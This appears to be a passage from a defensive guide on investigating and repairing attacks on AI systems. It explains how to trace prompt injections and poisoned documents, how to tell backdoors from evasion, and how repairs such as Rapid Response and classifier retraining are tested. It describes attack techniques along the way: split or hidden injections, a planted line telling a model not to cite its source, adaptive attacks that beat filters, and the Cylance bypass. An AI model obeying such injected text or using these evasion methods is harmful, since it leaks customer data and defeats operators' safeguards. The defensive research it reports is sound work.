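The retailer has a full record of the attack on its support assistant, and the company with the malware classifier has a copy of the altered password-stealing program. Analysts can use these samples to find out how the attacker made the input and which part of it caused the failure. They can also search the logs for related attempts and check whether the model was corrupted before the input arrived.

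### Which part of the input caused the failure?

The simplest method is a removal test, in which an analyst removes part of the input, replays the rest and sees whether the attack still works.

Suppose the assistant's prompt included eight retrieved documents, and document 6 contains the attacker's instructions. In the first round, the analyst replays the prompt with only documents 1 to 4 and then with only 5 to 8. The attack works only with the second group. In the second round, it works with 5 and 6 but not with 7 and 8. In the third, it works with 6 but not with 5. Each round halves the number of possible sources, so eight documents take three rounds and 1,024 would take ten. As a final check, the analyst replays the prompt with the other seven documents, and the attack should fail.

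The search takes longer when an attack is unreliable. At the retailer's success rate of 4 in 30, each group needs about 21 replays, so three rounds with two groups each take 126 replays. The analyst could halve that number by testing only one group per round and assuming the other is responsible if every replay fails. But if the replays failed by chance, the search would continue in the wrong documents and the analyst wouldn't know.

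The search also assumes that there is only one malicious document. Suppose the attacker planted instructions in documents 2 and 6, and either one is enough to trigger the attack. Each half then triggers the attack in the first round, and an analyst who follows only one half will leave the other document in the retrieval store. Removing documents one at a time is even worse, because the attack still works when either document is removed, so neither appears malicious.

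| What the attacker planted | Remove one document at a time | Test each document alone | Halve the group each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Two texts, either of which is enough | Misses both | Finds both | Finds one, or both if the analyst follows both halves |
| Two texts that work only together | Finds both | Misses both | Stalls if the texts are in different halves |

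To catch duplicates, the analyst can remove whatever the search finds, replay the prompt and search again until the attack stops.

#### Tools for longer prompts

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) extends the halving search to handle several planted texts. The tool divides the prompt's passages into as many as ten groups and adds the groups to the prompt in different random orders. As it adds each group, it measures how much that group raises the probability of the recorded output. A group that matters only in combination with another still gets a high score, because in some orders the other group is already there. The tool keeps the five best groups, halves them and repeats the process until each contains one passage. It reads the probabilities from the model, so it doesn't need a rare output to occur again. If a closed model doesn't reveal them, the tool can compare the wording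 of new outputs with that of the recorded output.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method. When a language model writes a word, it gives each earlier word a numerical weight, called attention, that affects how much the earlier word influences the new one. AttnTrace averages the five highest weights in each passage, because most of the others are noise. Two planted texts with the same aim tend to split the attention, so the tool repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of the passages, many of which contain fewer of the planted texts.

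The table compares these tools with the simpler tests on two datasets, using the open model Llama 3.1 8B. For MuSiQue, the researchers planted an instruction at five random places in documents of about 11,000 words, which they divided into 100-word passages. For HotpotQA, they planted five documents with false information among the 50 that a search retrieved. Precision is the share of flagged passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method flagged.

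| Method | Planted instructions: precision / recall | Time | False documents: precision / recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 17% / 13% | 192 seconds | 27% / 27% | 27 seconds |
| Test each passage alone | 94% / 77% | 4 seconds | 77% / 77% | 2 seconds |
| TracLLM | 94% / 77% | 404 seconds | 80% / 80% | 135 seconds |
| AttnTrace | 99% / 81% | 22 seconds | 95% / 95% | 8 seconds |

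Recall on the planted instructions looks lower than it should because each method flagged only five passages. An instruction can run across two passages, and the figures imply that about six contained some malicious text.

Testing each passage alone is a sensible first step because it was as accurate as TracLLM on the planted instructions and nearly 100 times faster. But when an attack on GPT-4o-mini needed two texts together, this method found only 14 per cent of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95 per cent. AttnTrace later matched TracLLM's recall on such attacks in about a twentieth of the time.

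AttnTrace needs access to a model's internal calculations, which a retailer that rents its model doesn't have. Wang and colleagues instead used Llama to analyse the outputs of closed models. When GPT-5 had followed planted instructions, the tool found 92 per cent of the malicious passages, and removing the five passages it flagged cut the attack's success rate from 60 per cent to zero. Llama may not attend to the same words as the closed model, so the retailer should confirm any result by replaying the prompt without the flagged passages.

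An attacker can also split an instruction into several pieces and scatter them. With four pieces, AttnTrace found 77 to 87 per cent of the malicious passages when it flagged five passages, and 88 to 98 per cent when it flagged ten, though more than half of those ten were harmless. In another test, the researchers acted as an attacker with full access to the model and tried to write a malicious text that attracted little attention. AttnTrace still found the text in every successful attack, but the test covered only one model and one dataset.

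Researchers also tested AttnTrace on a real research paper containing a hidden instruction for AI reviewers to praise it. GPT-4o-mini strongly recommended accepting the paper. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to search the 18,350-word paper and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first.

#### Finding the exact words

An analyst who wants to keep the honest part of a customer's case needs to know where the planted text begins and ends, not just which 100-word passage is responsible. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds these boundaries in three steps. It first divides the text into segments wherever neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning. It then uses a trained detector and a binary search to find the first segment at which the text so far looks like an injection, removes that segment and repeats. Finally, it looks for data that the attacker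 supplied along with the instruction, such as a false review for the model to repeat. The detector often misses this data because it contains no command, so the tool checks whether a segment makes the text after it less predictable.

PromptLocate's precision and recall were between 95 and 100 per cent on a set of short language tasks. Jia and colleagues also tested it on AgentDojo, which simulates agents doing office work. In the banking tests, removing the text it found cut the attack's success rate from 65 per cent to zero. In the tests with the messaging service Slack, it found only 73 per cent of the planted words, but removing them still cut the success rate from 92 to 5 per cent. The search took about 11 seconds on a modest graphics processor. The researchers then designed eight attacks to defeat particular steps in its method, for example by putting the data before the instruction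 or scattering full stops through it. Against these attacks, its score for overlap with the planted text, where 1 is a perfect match, stayed at 0.86 or higher.

Another experiment tested whether malicious reviews could be identified, so that a shop could look up who had posted them. For each of 30 products, the researchers took seven honest reviews and added three more with an injection split across them. A standard detector that checked each review separately missed 69 per cent of the malicious reviews in one version of the attack and 82 per cent in another. PromptLocate missed 2 and 4 per cent respectively, and wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent of the honest reviews.

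PromptLocate does badly on long inputs. When Wang and colleagues ran it on the MuSiQue documents, about 1,093 of the 1,173 tokens it flagged were harmless, probably because its detector was trained on shorter texts. It also can't find a planted document that contains a false statement but no instruction. An analyst with a long prompt could use AttnTrace to pick out a few passages and then run PromptLocate on those.

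Asking the assistant which document misled it is quicker than any of these methods, but the attacker can influence the answer. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to cite the sources of wrong answers that came from planted documents. On one dataset, it found 88 per cent of these sources. After the researchers added a sentence to each planted document telling the model not to cite that document, the figure fell to 50 per cent.

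The retailer doesn't need these tools for eight documents, because it can test each document alone and then try halving the set. They become useful when an assistant reads hundreds of passages or an agent draws on a large memory. In tests on a healthcare agent with 50 retrieved memory records, TracLLM found all three records planted by the AgentPoison attack, and removing the five records it flagged reduced the attack's success rate from 93 per cent to zero.

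### How was an altered image or file made?

The company may be able to get the original version of the altered malware, since password-stealing programs circulate widely and another victim or a malware collection may have a copy. Comparing the two files shows what the attacker changed. The analyst can then undo one change at a time and score the file again. Suppose the original scores 0.91 and the altered file scores 0.48, just under the quarantine threshold of 0.50. If removing the padding raises the score to 0.86, but restoring the original function names raises it only to 0.52, the padding accounts for most of the drop. Either change alone would have left the file above the threshold, so the attacker needed both.

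Analysts usually have only the altered image, as when a camera misreads a stop sign, so they have to estimate what the original looked like. An ordinary noise-removal program may produce a clean-looking picture but lose the faint pattern that fooled the classifier. In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a noise-removal model with a second requirement. The classifier's output for the restored image had to match its output for the true original, and its output for the estimated alteration had to match its output for the real one. Subtracting the restored image from the received one then gives an estimate of what the attacker added.

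The alteration may also contain clues about the attacker's tools. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023), Yao, Liu and colleagues used seven attack methods to make altered images against 135 image classifiers, which differed in architecture and other design choices. They then trained another model to infer, from an altered image, the design of the classifier used to make it. This worked on new images made with attack settings similar to those in training, but less well with different settings.

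Identifying the kind of model used to create an attack sample could help a company decide where to look next. If the alteration seems to come from a different kind of model than the company's, the attacker probably practised on a substitute, and the company's logs may contain no failed attempts. If it matches the company's own design, analysts should look for repeated queries or a stolen copy of the model. A match is weak evidence by itself, because many companies use the same few architectures.

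Most of this work concerns small digital changes to images, made with known attack methods. Stickers on a real sign look different as distance and light change, and a new method may leave a pattern that no existing tool recognises. Analysts can still test a guess about the method by using it to alter a new image and checking whether that image fools the classifier as the captured one did, although other methods might produce the same result.

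### Do separate queries belong to one campaign?

An attacker testing a model may send many nearly identical inputs, but an ordinary hash can't link them, because each input's hash is completely different.

Blacklight, a 2022 system by Li, Shan and colleagues, gives each image a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the image changes slightly. It rounds off the pixel values, divides the image into many overlapping strips, calculates a hash for each strip and keeps a small selection of the hashes as the fingerprint. Two nearly identical images share most of their strips, so their fingerprints share many hashes. When a new image matches an earlier one too closely, Blacklight rejects it. The comparison covers all accounts, so an attacker can't escape it by opening new ones. In tests against eight attacks that depend on repeated queries, Blacklight detected them all, often after a handful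 of queries.

A year later, Feng, Hooda and colleagues showed how to defeat Blacklight in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. Their attacker first sends test queries to learn how similar two images can be before the system rejects them. The attacker then makes later images just different enough to pass, while still learning from the answers. On several datasets, this raised the success rate against Blacklight and similar defences from almost zero to almost 100 per cent.

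Fingerprints can still help investigators after an attack. Investigators can accept much looser matches than a live system, which has to avoid rejecting honest customers, because a false match only takes them some time to check. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that an attempt was isolated, since the attacker may have spaced his queries deliberately.

Attackers can change the wording of their emails, which makes it a poor way to link them, so the retailer should also search its logs for the address where the assistant sent the customer's details. An attacker needs somewhere to receive stolen data and may reuse the same server across many differently worded emails. A link is more convincing if it is based on several kinds of evidence, such as the same server, the same planted document and the same hour of the night, rather than just one.

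#### Microsoft's study of recommendation poisoning

Similar wording can also come from a shared tool. Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". A website offers a button for summarising the page with AI. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for the summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations, and the user may not know why.

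Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind ("over 50" in the post's introduction) from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The prompts closely resembled one another, and Microsoft traced the practice to publicly available tools rather than to a single group. One of these tools is a ready-made code package called CiteMET, whose makers advertise such tools as a way to get a website into an assistant's memory.

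The study counts attempts but doesn't show how often they changed anyone's recommendations. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Email links also account for only some of the attempts, since many people would find these buttons on websites.

The post gives security teams searches to run on email, Teams messages and records of clicked links. The searches look for AI assistant URLs that include a prompt with words such as "remember", "trusted" or "citation". The click records are the most useful because they identify people whose assistants may have saved the instruction. Staff can then check those assistants' stored memories and delete suspicious entries. The searches will also flag some harmless prompts and miss malicious ones that use other words.

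### Did the input alone cause the failure, or was the model poisoned in training?

A removal test can mislead an analyst if the malware classifier has a backdoor that makes any file with a certain pattern score as clean. Removing the pattern from the captured file restores a high score, just as removing the padding would in an ordinary evasion. The analyst learns which part of the input matters, but not why the model responds to it. The reason affects the repair, because a poisoned model will accept other malware with the same pattern, and retraining it on the same data may reintroduce the backdoor.

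The company can look for further evidence in three ways:

- Copy the suspicious part into 100 unrelated malicious files. If nearly all of them pass, the part may be a planted trigger. But some evasion tricks, such as a block of harmless text that lowers any file's score, also work on many files.
- Score the captured file with a model from another supplier. If it passes there too, poisoning is a less likely explanation, because the other supplier probably didn't use the poisoned data. If it fails, either explanation remains possible.
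- Score it with the version from before the last retraining. If only the new version accepts the file, analysts should examine the training examples added in between.

Schneider and Breitinger propose a similar comparison for deciding whether someone has tampered with an image-recognition system. In their fictional case, a drone has dropped an object on a person. Investigators check whether the drone's model reacts more strongly than comparable models to objects connected with the incident. Schneider and Breitinger regard the result as circumstantial evidence.

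#### Tracing the error to training data

A company with the training data can apply a removal test to it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts with one input the model got wrong. The method groups the training examples by how they affect the model's internal numbers. It then uses "unlearning", a quick approximation of retraining without a group, to test whether the error depends on that group. It discards groups that don't contribute and divides the rest again, until only the suspected poison remains. Across six kinds of poisoning attack on image and malware classifiers, precision was above 98 per cent and recall above 96 per cent. These tests all began with a poisoned model, so the figures don't show how well the method would tell poisoning from evasion.

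In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) separated captured attack images into the clean picture and the trigger the attacker had added. They sorted the triggers by type and used them to build scanners that check other models for the same kind of backdoor. A company that had found one poisoned model could use such a scanner on the rest of its models.

Much of the recent work on language models traces planted text in retrieval stores rather than in training data. Wang and colleagues compared AttnTrace with two tools made for this purpose, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin. All three did about equally well when each planted text worked alone, but the two specialised tools did poorly when the attacker had split an instruction across several texts, because they score each text separately. These methods do not identify poisoned training examples, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

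The retailer can at least test its own part of the system. If the assistant leaks data even without the email and the retrieved documents, the cause is probably in the system prompt, the surrounding software or the model. If it leaks only when the email is present, the most likely explanation is an ordinary injection, although the email could contain a trigger for a poisoned model. To rule that out, the retailer needs the provider, which can compare the model's weights with a trusted earlier copy, look for backdoors and estimate which training examples influenced the output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that these methods are often approximate for large models and hard for outsiders to repeat, so the results can point to a cause but don't automatically prove it.

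They also want investigators to consider that there may have been no attack. An analyst who looks only for a malicious document may blame whichever document had the most influence, even if its author did nothing wrong.

### Who was the attacker, and what did the logs miss?

An attack sample rarely identifies the person who made it. The email's sender may have used a stolen account, and the server that received the data may be rented under a false name. Shared wording may point to a common tool, as in Microsoft's study. Recommendation poisoning is unusual because the prompt has to name the company it promotes, but the text doesn't show who at the company chose to use it, or whether an outside marketing agency did. To identify an attacker, investigators usually need records from email services, hosting companies or banks, and may need the police to obtain them.

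Samples also can't show attempts that nobody recorded. An attacker who practised on his own copy of a similar model may have sent the company only the final, successful file. Earlier emails may have disappeared when the retailer deleted old prompts, and some successful attacks may never have raised an alarm.

The samples a company has may also give a false picture of the attacks it faces. Suppose attackers send 50 crude injections and 50 subtle ones, and the retailer's defences catch 80 per cent of the crude ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. The retailer will have 40 crude samples and 5 subtle ones, and may conclude that nearly 90 per cent of the attacks are crude when only half are. The other 45 subtle injections will have got through.

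## Do repairs built from attack samples hold, and when can the function return?

The retailer's analysts have found the document that misled the support assistant, and staff have removed it. Another attacker can send the same instructions in a new email, so link fetching stays off until the retailer has a repair it can trust. Attack samples help build and test a repair, but a repair that blocks every saved sample may still fail against a reworded one.

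### Five kinds of repair

The times in this table are rough estimates, apart from those for the input classifier, which come from a company described below.

| Repair | Time needed | What it stops | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a pattern | Minutes | Copies and near copies | Small, if the pattern is rare in honest messages |
| Change the system prompt | An hour or so, plus testing | Some rewordings | Replies to unrelated questions may change |
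| Retrain an input classifier | About a day with a prepared process, otherwise days or weeks | Most variants of the known technique | Harmless inputs that resemble the attack get blocked |
| Retrain the model | Usually weeks | Known attacks, and an uncertain share of new ones | The model may refuse more or do some tasks worse |
| Redesign permissions | Minutes if a switch exists, days or weeks if engineers have to build one | One kind of harmful action, however the attacker words the request | Tasks that need the removed permission |

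The retailer can make any of these repairs except retraining the model, because it rents the model. It can also combine them by blocking the known email tonight and retraining its input classifier tomorrow while engineers work on permissions.

Even a pattern block can stop legitimate messages. If the retailer blocks a sentence from the attack email, it also blocks the customer who forwards that email to ask whether it is genuine. A retrained classifier makes the same kind of mistake on a larger scale, as Anthropic's new filter for Claude Fable 5 did with harmless coding requests.

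Redesigning permissions works differently because the repair is in ordinary software. Suppose the assistant mostly fetches links to check where a parcel is. Engineers could replace the tool with one that accepts only an order number and builds the courier's web address itself. An injection could still mislead the model, but the model could no longer write a customer's details into an address the attacker chose. Customers would no longer be able to send the assistant a link and ask about it. CoSAI advises teams to fix the underlying weakness and not just the symptom. For prompt injection, redesigning permissions is probably as close to that as a deployer can get.

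### Rapid Response, step by step

Developers have searched for years without finding a defence that stops all jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed accepting that some will succeed and concentrating on blocking each new kind soon after it appears, using a four-step method.

1. Observe a few successful jailbreaks of each kind. In the main test, the defender saw only one.
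2. Generate variants. A language model summarises how the captured jailbreak works and then writes new ones in the same style that ask for other harmful things. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each kind and called this step "proliferation".
3. Train an input classifier on the variants, along with harmless queries that real people had sent to ChatGPT. The classifier was Llama Guard 2, from Meta. The researchers then adjusted its blocking threshold to keep refusals of harmless queries near their previous level.
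4. Test the classifier on attacks it has not seen. Some used the same technique to ask for different things. Others used an altered technique. For example, a classifier that had trained on requests written in one code faced requests in another.

The test covered six kinds of jailbreak and three language models. On average, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6 per cent and that of altered attacks by 93.6 per cent. At those rates, an attack that used to work 50 times in 100 would work about 0.2 times in 100 if it was familiar and 3.2 times in 100 if it was altered.

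Peng and colleagues also tried four other repairs with the same samples. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to block. After a single example, the patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse than the classifier on altered attacks. Another repair added a protective instruction to every user's prompt. It did better than the classifier when neither had any generated variants, but adding variants improved it only slightly. Variants helped the classifier much more, lowering the average success rate across both sets of attacks from 12 per cent when it trained only on the captured jailbreaks to about 1.3 per cent with the full set of variants.

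The method depends on the operator finding out about a successful jailbreak, and by then the harmful answer has already gone out. Peng and colleagues therefore consider it best suited to cases where one failure does little damage and an attacker needs many successes. It suits a chatbot that someone has provoked into swearing better than it suits the retailer, where one success gives a stranger a customer's address.

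The researchers also chose the alterations in advance, so the figure for altered attacks doesn't measure how well the retrained classifier resists someone who studies it and searches for a way round it. The low refusal rate may be slightly understated, because the harmless queries used for training and testing came from the same collection.

### Updating defences in production

Companies now use this approach on live systems. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted Rapid Response in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards.

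The most detailed account of such a system comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells an input and output filter for language models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system updates this filter. Staff first confirm that a new kind of attack or harmful request has got through, and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. Many of the harmless ones are written to resemble the harmful ones, so that the filter can't simply learn to block a topic or a writing style. The system retrains the filter and releases it only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The score (F1) falls when the filter misses attacks and when it blocks harmless requests.

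An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours doing the same work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language for which the models that write the training data had little material, and staff took over.

Two of the threats show why it is important to count both kinds of error.

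| Threat | Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | Before the update | 43% | 18% |
| | After | 99% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreaks that use role-play | Before the update | 97% | 67% |
| | After | 98% | 1.7% |

The old filter caught role-play attacks well, but it also blocked two-thirds of the harmless role-play requests in the test. Counting only the attacks caught would have missed this problem, which the update mostly fixed.

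The gains did not carry over well to other techniques. One later threat disguised requests in mathematical symbols. The original filter scored 58 on it, and only 69 after five updates for other threats. The update aimed at this threat raised the score to 97. A team using this method should therefore expect to repeat it for each new technique.

Ming and colleagues, who include Sangfor employees, tested the company's own product on live traffic that earlier versions had let through and on reproductions of published attacks. This is a good test of whether earlier attacks still work.

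Retraining on captured attacks can also let an attacker corrupt the next classifier. Huang and colleagues showed that specially prepared jailbreaks, if they get into the collected samples, can make the classifier block harmless requests or miss later attacks. Partly for this reason, Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat. A team should also read a sample of the generated training data, because a captured jailbreak may look ordinary to the person who approves it.

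#### Anthropic's classifiers

Sometimes new attacks expose a design fault in a defence that more training examples are not enough to fix. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic, which had one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's replies. Testers got past both by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model reply in disguised terms that meant nothing without the question. Anthropic replaced the pair with a classifier that checks the reply together with the question.

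The new classifier needed more compute to run, so Anthropic put a lightweight check in front of it. It reads signals inside the language model while the model writes, and passes about 5.5 per cent of conversations to the full classifier. The finished system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the first version of the redesign.

Anthropic tried this system on real traffic in December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a new filter judges live requests without acting on them. It flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, compared with 0.38 per cent in the company's earlier published figures. For a retailer that handles 2,000 emails a day, that would mean one flagged email a day instead of about eight.

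Human testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get the system to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers had found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design. The new rate per attempt is almost four times lower, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally weak, chance would produce a gap this large about 15 per cent of the time.

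Cunningham and colleagues report that, for an intermediate version, no tester in the paid programme found a single attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds such an attack therefore depends partly on who the testers are.

### What happens when the attacker studies the repair

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks against 12 published defences for language models. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attacks got past all 12 defences, with success rates above 90 per cent for most. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

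Their automated attacks all repeat the same loop. A program proposes several attack texts, tries them, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. The researchers did not tightly limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

The table groups some of the results by the kind of repair they most resemble.

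| Kind of repair | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Changed prompt | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Retrained model | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Retrained model | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Input classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
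| Input classifier | PIGuard | 71% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2 per cent. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with and without the prompt-based defences. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while at least one person eventually succeeded at every task.

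Conditions favoured the attacker in some respects. When the researchers attacked classifiers, for instance, their program received the classifier's confidence score after each try, which showed whether it was getting closer. A retailer can hide that score, which slows the search but probably doesn't prevent it, since the people in the competition succeeded with limited feedback.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences worked by taking permissions away from the model, so the results are little evidence of whether that kind of repair holds.

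### Why both results can be true

Rapid Response cut the success rate of altered attacks by more than 90 per cent. In a separate study, which measured something different, adaptive attacks beat most of the tested defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

Suppose a repaired classifier blocks 94 per cent of the variants of an attack. If a test sends each variant once, only 6 per cent get through and the repair looks excellent. But an attacker who can try 50 independent variants and needs only one to work will succeed with probability 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95 per cent, which makes the repair nearly useless against him. A real attacker does better still, because he learns from each failure.

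The first test estimates how well the repair works against people who copy an attack they found online, perhaps with small changes. The second estimates how well it works against someone who is targeting this particular system and has time to work on it. Most operators face many attackers of the first kind and a few of the second, and seldom know the proportions. A repair that stops only copied attacks is still useful because it stops most attacks and leaves staff fewer incidents to investigate.

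Nasr and colleagues attacked defences that stayed the same during the search. Rapid Response assumes that the defender will update the classifier again after the next successful attack, so Nasr and colleagues' results don't directly refute it. Whether it works against a determined attacker depends on who is faster. A 16-hour update would keep ahead of an attacker who needs a week to find a new method, but not one who needs an afternoon. The defender also has to notice the new attack first, and an attacker who keeps quiet may go on using it for months.

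### The Cylance malware detector

In 2019, Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, sold widely used antivirus software that relied on a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. On 18 July, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to make the software classify known malware as harmless.

The researchers had found that the product was biased in favour of a popular video game. SC Media reported that Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's program files, perhaps to stop the detector from raising false alarms about them. When the researchers added text copied from the game to the end of malicious programs, the programs still ran and the detector usually scored them as safe.

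According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the bypass worked on all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90 per cent of a larger set of 384. Analysing the product, developing the method and writing it up took about a week.

#### What Cylance disputed and changed

Cylance objected to calling the method a "universal bypass" and reported that it worked about 50 per cent of the time in the company's own tests. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from Carnegie Mellon University's vulnerability centre, gives that figure and an independent one of about 85 per cent, and adds that the attacker's effort would be low either way. That seems right, since even at 50 per cent an attacker would rarely need to try more than a few programs to get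 one past the detector.

Skylight had not told Cylance before publishing, so Cylance had to make its repair while anyone could read how the attack worked. Most researchers warn the company first, as Loeb (2019) pointed out in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. One of Skylight's researchers told SearchSecurity that they did not regard the method as a software vulnerability.

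Cylance released a patch three days later, on 21 July, and installed it automatically. The patch added checks to the software that reads each file, so that it could detect tampering before the file was scored. It also changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate from the model. The company therefore did more than add Skylight's files to its training data.

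#### Did the fix last?

Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had "fully remediated" the problem. The centre expected the patch to stop the text that Skylight had used and to make similar methods harder to find. But it thought the features left in the model were almost certainly enough for attackers to exploit, judging by how neural networks had failed in other fields such as face recognition. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made them harder to manipulate.

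On 7 September, nearly seven weeks after the patch, Skylight updated its post, *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), to say that the method still worked on the home edition of the product. That day it also published the list of text it had held back in July. A repair can fail because it has not reached every version of a product, so a team should check every version before declaring an incident closed.

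It is unclear how well the patch held on the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center's warning gives no success rate for attacks after the patch, and Cylance's figure of 50 per cent is for the original attack. Without a test by someone trying to beat the patched detector, customers had only the company's assurance. The centre advised them to install the patch and keep other defences, such as a scanner on the mail server. It advised makers of such products to keep using signatures and fixed rules alongside machine learning.

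### Testing a repair

CoSAI recommends that teams try to reproduce the attack, run penetration tests and have testers attack the system before it returns to production. It doesn't say how many tests are enough or what result counts as a pass, so each team has to set its own criteria. The team should write these down before seeing any results, because managers who want the function back will be tempted to accept whatever result they get.

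#### Replay the samples

Staff first replay each saved attack sample against both the repaired system and the old configuration. If the attack now fails on both, something other than the repair may have stopped it, so the test doesn't show that the repair works.

#### Calculate what a clean result means

If an attack never works in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n. This follows from the formula used earlier to plan replays, in which a team needs about 3/p runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an attack with success rate p work at least once. After 300 failed trials, the success rate is probably below 1 per cent, since an attack with a 1 per cent success rate would have only about a 4.9 per cent chance of failing every time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

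If the attack works once in the 300 trials, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, and two successes raise it to about 2.1 per cent. Staff shouldn't discard a success as a fluke and start counting again.

The limit applies only to the kind of attack in the trials. Replaying one email 300 times tests only that email, and using the same language model to write 300 variants tests only the kinds of variants that model tends to write. An attacker can try something else, and no number of clean trials on old attacks can establish a limit on how often a new one will work. Rerunning one file through the malware classifier adds no information, so the company needs 300 different altered files.

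#### Test variants that the repair has not seen

A classifier usually does well on the examples it trained on, so the team should set aside some samples before it builds the repair and use them only for testing. Holding out every sample of one attack technique is better still. If the retailer has captured some injections hidden in emails and others hidden in attached documents, it can train on the emails and test on the documents. A much worse result on the documents than on the emails suggests that the classifier has learned what the emails look like and little about injections in general.

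#### Let specialists attack the repair

Replays and variants only show whether known attacks still work. To learn how well the repair resists an opponent, the retailer needs testers who know how it works and try to beat it. They should have a fixed amount of time and report how long each success took. If a tester gets past the classifier in two hours, the classifier at best stops copies of known attacks, and link fetching should stay off until some other measure protects it. If several good testers fail for a week, the retailer has learned that a successful attack takes a lot of effort, though another tester might still find one. The next section covers who these testers are and how to bring them in.

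Specialists should test a permission change differently, by looking for ways around the rule, such as another tool that can reach the internet or a trusted site that passes data on to others. It hardly matters in this test whether the model follows the injection.

#### Measure wrongly blocked inputs

The same arithmetic applies to harmless inputs. If a new filter passes 300 legitimate emails without blocking any, it may still block up to 1 per cent of such emails, or 20 a day at the retailer. Showing that the rate is below 0.05 per cent would require about 6,000 legitimate emails with none blocked, and three days of shadow deployment would provide that many.

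A test on average traffic can miss a problem that affects only a few people, so the test should also include harmless inputs that resemble attacks. For the retailer, these might be messages from customers reporting suspicious emails or from software developers who paste in code. The company with the malware classifier can rescore the 15,000 outside programs it has saved (500 a day for 30 days) and should look at every program whose verdict has changed.

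### How good does the repair have to be?

The figures from the earlier decision to disable link fetching can also help decide when to restore it. Keeping it off costs the retailer $2,000 an hour. With the attack confirmed, leaving it on without a repair would cost 0.9 × $40,000, or $36,000 an hour. Restoring it is worthwhile if the repair reduces that loss to less than $2,000 an hour, which means stopping more than 94.4 per cent of it.

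Before the repair, the attack worked in 4 of 30 replays, or 13.3 per cent. If the loss is proportional to the success rate, the rate has to fall to about 0.74 per cent. By the rule above, the retailer would need about 405 clean trials to be confident that the rate was that low, so 300 would not quite be enough.

The calculation assumes that the attacker sends the same kind of email as before. If he finds a version that works as well as the original, the loss returns to $36,000 an hour, and the retailer then depends on staff turning the function off again quickly. A ten-minute delay would cost $6,000. The calculation also treats a leaked address as a sum of money, although the retailer can't get the address back. Both are reasons to require more than the break-even figure, or to restore the function in a form that can't leak. The parcel-tracking tool that accepts only an order number could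 return as soon as engineers have tested the code. General link fetching could wait for a better repair, or stay off if few customers miss it.

### Returning the function in stages

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with criteria for each phase, management approval at the important points and closer monitoring throughout. A plan for the retailer's link fetching might look like this, with invented figures.

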